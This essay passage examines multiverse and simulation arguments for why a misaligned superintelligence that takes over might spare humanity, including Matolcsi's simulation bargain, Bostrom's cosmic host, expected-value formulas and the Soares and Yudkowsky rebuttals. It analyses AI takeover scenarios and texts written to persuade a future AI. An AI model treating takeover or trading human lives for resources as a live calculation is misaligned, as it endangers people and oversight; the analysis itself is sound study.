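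Yudkowsky's writing contains both evidence and emotion. Carlsmith finds it most powerful when it is about death, especially in Yudkowsky's essay about his brother Yehuda, who died at nineteen. Grief may have shaped Yudkowsky's stance, but he and an optimist can both estimate the danger from AI without first deciding how to feel about the universe.

Carlsmith doesn't think that deep atheists lack spirituality. Many rationalists, he says, treat facing the truth as almost sacred, and would refuse a machine that gave them pleasant illusions even if it did no harm to their other goals. He is more concerned about where distrust can lead, and the closing essay of the same series returns to the problems of always wanting control and never letting go. People who can't trust nature, other people or AI may conclude that they have to control the future themselves. Thiel fears that kind of control, which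 would be dangerous whether a doomer or an optimist held it.

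## Arguments from the multiverse and from simulations

Other arguments for hope depend on things outside the visible universe. If reality contains many versions of Earth, humanity may survive on some of them. If somebody is simulating or watching this world, an AI may have a selfish reason to treat people well. Nobody has observed the other worlds or the watchers, so these arguments are easier to compare to religion than forecasts about computers are. They are still precise enough to check, and most of them depend on a few unknown probabilities.

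### Survival in some branch

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only probabilities, such as a 50% chance that an atom will decay within an hour. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed that both outcomes happen. In his view, now called the *many-worlds* interpretation, the world divides into branches, and the atom decays in some but not in others. Each branch has a weight that plays the role of probability in ordinary physics. Physicists still disagree about whether the other branches exist.

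If other branches of the multiverse do exist, humanity may survive in some of them, but this is less comforting than it sounds for someone worried about AI. Suppose the branches where people survive have 10% of the total weight. The people in the other 90% still die, just as they would in a single world with a 90% chance of catastrophe. Raising the surviving share from 10% to 90% would be an enormous achievement, yet in both cases humanity would survive somewhere, and all the survivors would see a world that had avoided catastrophe.

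In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that if the many-worlds interpretation is correct, advanced civilisations almost certainly exist in some branch. He adds that a branch with very little weight may deserve very little attention, so the expected amount of advanced civilisation could be the same as if there were only one world.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) quotes and answers a further objection from Nate Soares. A person who gives humanity a 20% chance of survival is describing her own uncertainty, and need not believe that humanity survives in 20% of the branches that start from today. Whether people can build a safe superintelligence depends partly on facts about computer science, which are the same in every branch. If the problem is far too hard for present-day researchers, they will fail in almost every branch.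 Soares suspects that the result is already settled the same way in nearly all branches, and that we don't know which way.

### Quantum immortality

Some people take the consolation further and argue that they personally can't die. They reason that nobody experiences being dead, so if the world keeps branching, each person will always find herself in a branch where she is alive. This idea, called *quantum immortality*, extends easily from one person to all of humanity.

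Suppose a machine tosses a quantum coin once a minute and kills a woman if it lands tails. Under the many-worlds interpretation, after ten tosses she is alive in branches that hold 1/1,024 of the total weight. The eleventh toss will halve that weight, as the first did, though she remembers ten heads in a row and may feel that something is protecting her. Her memory doesn't show that she is protected, because many-worlds guarantees that somebody with that memory will exist even if nothing protects her. For the same reason, humanity's survival of the Cold War doesn't guarantee that it will survive AI, whatever view one takes of observation selection effects.

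A believer can reply that the woman should still expect to live, because she will only experience the branches where she lives. That reply describes what she will notice but ignores how much of her future is lost. If she has children, they lose their mother in branches that carry 1,023/1,024 of the total weight, and she has good reason to care about them. Most deaths are also slower than the one the machine causes. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that someone who always ends up in a branch where she is barely alive should expect to become more and more injured and ill. A war with a superintelligence would leave many branches where people survive in that condition.

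In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares said that "oblivion" was his top suggestion for what people should expect after an intelligence explosion. He granted that somebody who insists that death can't be experienced might expect something very strange instead. Many beings might have a use for a copy of her mind, and few of them would be her friends. He also described a friend who tossed a quantum coin for a treat, lost, and mourned that a different person would get to eat it. Most people would probably feel the same way about a luckier version of themselves who survives.

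### The Alpha Omega argument

Arguments about simulators and older powers don't rely on humanity's luck. They aim to show that a selfish AI would choose to spare people. One of the simplest is *The Alpha Omega Theorem*, a post on LessWrong whose full title promises to make an AI friendly "with the fear of God". It addresses a newly built superintelligence, which it calls Beta Omega, and has three premises:

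- An older superintelligence, Alpha Omega, probably exists already, since it would be surprising if the new one were the first anywhere.
- The older one dominates the universe, because it had a head start. It may even be running the simulation in which the new one lives.
- The older one is benevolent, at least in the weak sense that it has allowed humans to exist.

The new AI would therefore be foolish to harm humans, because it would be defying something much stronger than itself. The post calls its conclusion a theorem, but none of the premises is proved. The argument requires only that the AI should take the premises seriously enough to be careful.

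The third premise is the weakest. One reader objected that if human existence shows that Alpha Omega wants humans to exist, then human misery shows that it wants them to be miserable, and the new AI should leave the misery alone. The writer answered that human life has been getting better, which suggests that Alpha Omega favours improvement. But improvement so far doesn't show good intentions, since a farmer also feeds turkeys well before slaughtering them. Another reader noted that people see no sign of a superintelligence at work nearby. If one exists, it is either too far away to have shown any wishes about humans or content to let them suffer. If it is very far away, a malicious AI might have billions of years to act freely before anything arrived to punish it.

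The argument can also make safety work look unnecessary. A reader asked why anyone should worry about rogue AI if a kind and dominant power exists. The writer replied that believing in God doesn't stop him from going to the doctor. This is sensible, but it implies that the older power can't be relied on to step in. The same writer later listed three sorts of possible watcher (aliens, time travellers and simulators), gave each a 50% chance of existing, and calculated an 87.5% chance that at least one exists. The arithmetic is correct if the three are independent, but no evidence supports the 50% figures, and an AI that knew a watcher existed still wouldn't know what the watcher wanted.

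Turchin (2021) addresses *Message to Any Future AI* to the AI itself and gives it several selfish reasons not to exterminate humanity. He writes mainly for an unfriendly AI, since a benevolent one may not need persuading. He asks the AI to use the latest authorised version of the text, and says that if he dies, a person he won't name will authorise updates.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom uses "cosmic host" for the being or beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, and he includes galactic civilisations, simulators, superintelligences and gods. He thinks such a host probably exists because it could exist in many ways. The universe may be infinite, in which case it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations, or people may be living in a simulation, or a religion may be true. He also counts superintelligences that humans have yet to build.

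The host might have norms, as clubs and countries do. Its members could agree on these by meeting, or by predicting one another's choices without making contact. Bostrom compares humanity to a guest who should follow the house rules, or to a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment who should leave the window open if everybody else wants that, even if he is strong enough to close it. Bostrom thinks people have both moral and selfish reasons to build a superintelligence that would be a "good cosmic citizen". He adds that it may be arrogant to insist that human norms prevail at all costs.

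Bostrom also suggests that the host may want humans to build superintelligence, and may dislike delays that greatly raise the risk that they never do. Accelerationists could cite this in their favor, but Bostrom qualifies it heavily. He is less concerned about a short pause that would end by itself, as when a company with a year's lead spends six months checking its safety measures. He worries more about a worldwide moratorium, because the institutions that enforce it might make it permanent. He also finds it very unclear whether the host would prefer the character of a superintelligence built sooner. He says the host may want people to solve the alignment problem first, as long as the delay doesn't greatly raise the risk of permanent failure.

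Bostrom does not conclude that the host will rescue humanity, that it is kind, or that AI will turn out well. The host may be unable to reach this part of the universe, or may choose not to interfere. It might be satisfied with a superintelligence that cooperates with other civilisations and cares little about people. In an appendix, he considers a host that consists mostly of AIs whose makers failed to align them. If such failures usually produce the same goal, those AIs may want humans to fail too, since that would add another AI with their goal. If failures produce many competing goals, the host may prefer humans to succeed, because human wishes are easier to satisfy. He calls the manuscript a draft and says it leaves out many considerations needed for a final judgement.

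Bostrom's idea of a cosmic host is closer in content to a religious belief than anything in MIRI's case for catastrophe, because it explicitly allows for supernatural beings. But he treats God as one possibility among several, and he doesn't ask anyone to worship the host.

### Matolcsi's bargain

David Matolcsi's proposal is more specific than either of these, because he says who the watchers would be and what they would pay. If humanity builds a safe superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe, Matolcsi wants it to spend a small part of its wealth simulating many societies that are about to build advanced AI. In some of the simulations, an AI with the wrong goals will take over, and the simulators will watch what it does.

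To earn a reward, the AI must prevent anybody from building a dangerous rival, leave humans otherwise unharmed, and rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this early, before it is clever enough to work out whether its world is real. If it complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, or first tries to test whether it is in a simulation, the most it can receive is a computer to run on.

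Suppose that an AI with the wrong goals takes over the real Earth. It can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations. Sparing humans would lose it one planet if the world is real and gain it ten if the world is simulated, so even an AI whose only goal is making paperclips may decide to spare them. It may later become certain that its world is real, but by then it will have rewritten its code so that people stay safe.

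The many-worlds interpretation can make it seem more likely that we are in a simulation, as an example from Bostrom shows. Suppose a quantum coin toss decides whether a simulator will ever exist, and that a simulator would make 1,000 copies of our history. In a single world, we might put the chance that we are in a simulation at about 50%. If both results of the toss happen, the copies certainly exist, in branches with half of the total weight. They outweigh the originals by 500 to 1, which suggests a probability of about 99.8%. But the average number of copies is 500 in both cases, so Bostrom thinks that someone who values all branches impartially may have no reason to act differently.

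Matolcsi isn't proposing a trick, despite the word "bamboozle" in his title. People in lucky worlds would give up planets to save people in unlucky ones, and he accepts that those planets could have held happy lives. He compares the scheme to *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each keep their side of a bargain because they can predict that the other will.

### When mercy pays

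Whether an AI should accept depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the probability, from the AI's point of view, that it is in a simulation whose owners reward mercy. Let *r* be the reward and *c* the cost of sparing humans if no such owners exist. Sparing humans pays, on average, if

pr > (1 − p)c

Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion into space by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. If the AI gives up one billionth of those resources for a reward of one millionth, the reward is 1,000 times what it gives up, so *p* has to exceed only about one in a thousand. At Matolcsi's rate of ten planets for one, *p* has to exceed one in eleven, or about 9%.

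Delay can greatly increase the loss. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that about one five-billionth of the reachable universe becomes unreachable every year as space expands. If alien civilisations are also claiming territory, he thinks a year's delay could mean losing up to one part in 100 million. With the same reward of one millionth, *p* would then have to exceed about 1%.

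So far, every simulator who cares about humans wants them to live. But some simulators might reward an AI for killing them. The host of misaligned AIs that Bostrom describes might do so, as might somebody who is testing how ruthlessly an AI pursues its goal. Let *q* be the probability of a simulator who pays the same reward for the opposite behaviour. Sparing humans now pays if

(p − q)r > (1 − p − q)c

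The table applies this to a cost of one billionth and a reward of one millionth. The probabilities are only illustrative.

| Simulator rewards mercy (*p*) | Simulator rewards the opposite (*q*) | Difference | Difference needed | Does mercy pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.1% | Yes |
| 2% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | Yes |
| 2% | 1.95% | 0.05% | 0.1% | No |
| 2% | 2% | 0% | 0.1% | No |
| 1% | 2% | −1% | 0.1% | No |

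An AI that assigns a 2% probability to simulators who reward it for sparing humans will spare them in some cases but not others. Its choice depends on how far that probability exceeds the probability of simulators who reward it for killing them. If the two probabilities and the rewards are equal, the AI kills people to keep the billionth of its resources that sparing them would use. If the cruel simulators offer a larger reward, they could outweigh the merciful ones even if they are less likely to exist.

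Matolcsi has some grounds for thinking that *p* is larger than *q*. Many people would give up a few distant planets to save their families, and it is hard to think of anyone who would give them up for the opposite. He wrote his post partly as evidence for a future AI to find, and he promises to fund the simulations himself if he lives until that is possible. It is less clear that this reasoning applies to simulators who aren't descended from humans.

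Lucius Bushnaq pointed out in the comments on Matolcsi's post that an AI could also run simulations of its own, and that if it is much more likely than humanity to win, it could counter humanity's simulations with fewer. Suppose that humanity has one chance in 1,000 of winning and would run a million simulations if it did. The AI would need to run only about 100,000 to make its younger self 99% confident that it isn't in a human simulation. Matolcsi replied that running simulations takes few resources compared with the reward. An AI that values every planet equally wouldn't give up ten planets to save one, but plenty of humans would, so he thinks the AI would struggle to offer more than they would.

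Bushnaq doubted that the number of simulations should matter. He thought a sensible AI would consider only how likely humanity had been to win and how much it would give in return, and that if the chance was small, the deal might get humanity one more year rather than a billion. Greenblatt answered that even a hundred-millionth of an AI's resources would probably be enough to keep people alive.

### The replies by Soares and Yudkowsky

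Soares had argued against simulation bargains before Matolcsi wrote his post. He accepted that some copies of our world may be simulations, but saw no particular reason why their owners would reward an AI for being "nice to the monkeys". He also argued that a sensible AI ignores threats, since giving in to one invites more. Matolcsi agrees about threats but says his offer is not a threat, because an AI that refuses it would still get a computer to live on.

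Soares's more technical objection is that the worlds where humanity survives may be too few to make the trade. If survival required 75 even-odds quantum events to go humanity's way, the surviving branches would have about one part in 38 sextillion of the total weight. Even if they gave away everything they owned, they could not secure a single star for the branches that failed. Matolcsi answered that the resources could come from any civilisation much like ours, including one whose history diverged 200 years ago, and not only from branches that split off today.

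He also applied the number to Soares himself, since quantum accidents helped to determine which child Soares's parents had. If such accidents over several decades could hardly change humanity's chances, he argued, then Soares's whole career could hardly change them either, and Soares would do more good by buying mosquito nets. Soares replied that the number was a threshold and not an estimate, and that 75 accidents could have a much larger effect over decades than over a few years, because they could change who was born.

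Matolcsi proposed a bet, to be decided by judges, and Soares conceded an important point while they were settling the terms. He had thought that simulators would waste most of their payments on civilisations that had never existed. He now accepted that they could watch for real aliens who were about to build a dangerous AI, and make the offer to that AI. He still prefers a simpler version without simulations, in which an AI keeps copies of human minds and sells them to aliens it meets. He expects whatever follows to be "weird rather than nice", because the buyers would have their own purposes.

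Other readers doubted that the lucky survivors would keep the promise. Wei Dai compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up, which he would ignore as an adult. Matolcsi thinks that a rich adult might well honour such a vow if it cost him only a hundred-millionth of his fortune. This seems right about some adults, and the scheme would work with only a few of them, but an AI on the real Earth would have to guess how many such adults there will be.

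In his best-known reply, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) argues against accelerationists who think that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. Sparing Earth would mean giving up the roughly 0.000000045% of the Sun's light that reaches it. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. Yudkowsky adds that trade would not save humans whose work was worth less than their upkeep, just as it did not save horses from the glue factory.

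In terms of the formula, Yudkowsky shows that a tiny *c* is not enough, because if *p* is zero, any *c* above zero is too much. Soares also assumes complete indifference in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Several readers complained that Arnault is a poor example, since he has given around $100 million to charity, and that humans would only be asking to keep what they already have. Another reader asked whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if other billionaires would hear about it. Another thought that a superintelligence would regard humans as a type of rock, and that nobody's reputation suffers for breaking a rock.

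Yudkowsky answers the charity point by saying that Arnault could spend the $77 if he wanted to, but that whether he does depends almost entirely on his wanting to. Matolcsi could accept this, because his proposal is an attempt to make the AI want to spare humanity. The essay therefore refutes the argument from the size of the solar system but not the case for the bargain. Yudkowsky has himself mentioned that an AI might store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later.

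Greenblatt gives several reasons why an AI might have a slight motive to keep people alive, including simulations, trade and the possibility that it cares about them a little. He guesses that if misaligned AI took over, about half of all living people would die, and that the chance of complete extinction would be about 25%. MIRI expects far worse. A slight motive wouldn't stop an AI from killing billions of people if that helped it to win. Matolcsi admits this about his own scheme too, and lists other ways it could fail. For example, the AI might have goals so horrible that rewarding it would be wrong, or it might refuse to give up a real planet for a hypothetical one.

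### Pascal's wager

Pascal's wager relies on an infinite reward. A believer gains eternal happiness if God exists and loses very little if he doesn't, so any probability above zero is enough to justify belief. The usual reply is the *many-gods objection*, that other gods might punish Christians or reward atheists. Those rewards could be infinite too, so she can't use the wager to decide which god to follow.

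Arguments about simulators have the same structure, with the AI in the place of the doubter and *q* standing for the rival gods. But Matolcsi's rewards are finite, so probability matters. An AI that puts *p* at one in a million should refuse his offer of ten planets for one, whereas Pascal's doubter could never refuse. This makes the bargain more reasonable than the wager, as long as the reward isn't raised to make up for a low probability. But Matolcsi thinks the simulators' universe might be vastly larger than ours, in which case *r* could be enormous. What the AI gives up by being merciful would then be irrelevant, and even a minute difference between *p* and *q* would determine its choice. The AI would have to compare the wishes of all the simulators it could imagine, which is the position that Pascal's critics describe.

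*The Alpha Omega Theorem* itself raises the comparison and replies that the many-gods objection treats all religions as equally probable. It suggests weighting each religion by its number of followers, which favors Christianity, the writer's own religion. A commenter asked about Krishna, Hera and the Amitabha Buddha, and pointed out that the percentages have changed drastically through history. A falling birth rate can reduce a religion's share of followers, but presumably doesn't make its god less likely to exist. The method is even less useful to an AI, because there are no equivalent figures for simulators.

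Matolcsi has a better answer to the many-gods objection, since he can point to particular people who want to reward mercy and explain their reasons. His answer is incomplete because he knows about humans but is guessing about everybody else. He calls the simulators "gods" and notes that believing in them is practically deism, the belief in a creator who doesn't intervene. In a footnote, he says he sometimes tries to pray in case they answer, though he doubts it works. He uses the word "gods" for more than effect, but anyone can check his formula without sharing his religious practice.

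He also describes a wager with the opposite conclusion. An AI might think that simulators almost certainly exist but still act as though its world were real, because it would have much more at stake if they didn't exist and it could take over a whole universe.

### "The most entertaining outcome"

Elon Musk has often said that the most entertaining outcome is the most likely. The remark can be taken as a joke about the news, but it can also be turned into an argument about simulations. In this argument, bored simulators switch off dull worlds and leave interesting ones running, so anyone who still exists should expect more excitement.

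The argument works only if simulators exist, want entertainment, and enjoy the same things as Musk. For about 3 billion years, life on Earth consisted mostly of microbes, which suggests that simulators either don't exist or are willing to wait a very long time for entertainment. An entertaining outcome also isn't necessarily good for the people in it. Audiences enjoy films about killer robots, while a film about a long period of sensible regulation would be dull. Doomers could therefore cite Musk's rule, if it were true, as easily as optimists could.

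The rule could be tested, but probably not with the examples people usually offer, because elections and company scandals that ended like comedies are easier to remember than those with dull endings. A fair test would ask a panel to pick the most entertaining answer to each of, say, 200 questions about future events. If forecasters gave those answers a 30% chance on average, about 60 should come true. If 100 did, luck would be a poor explanation. Even then, the most likely reason would be that forecasters underestimate surprises, and the test wouldn't show whether a simulator was watching.
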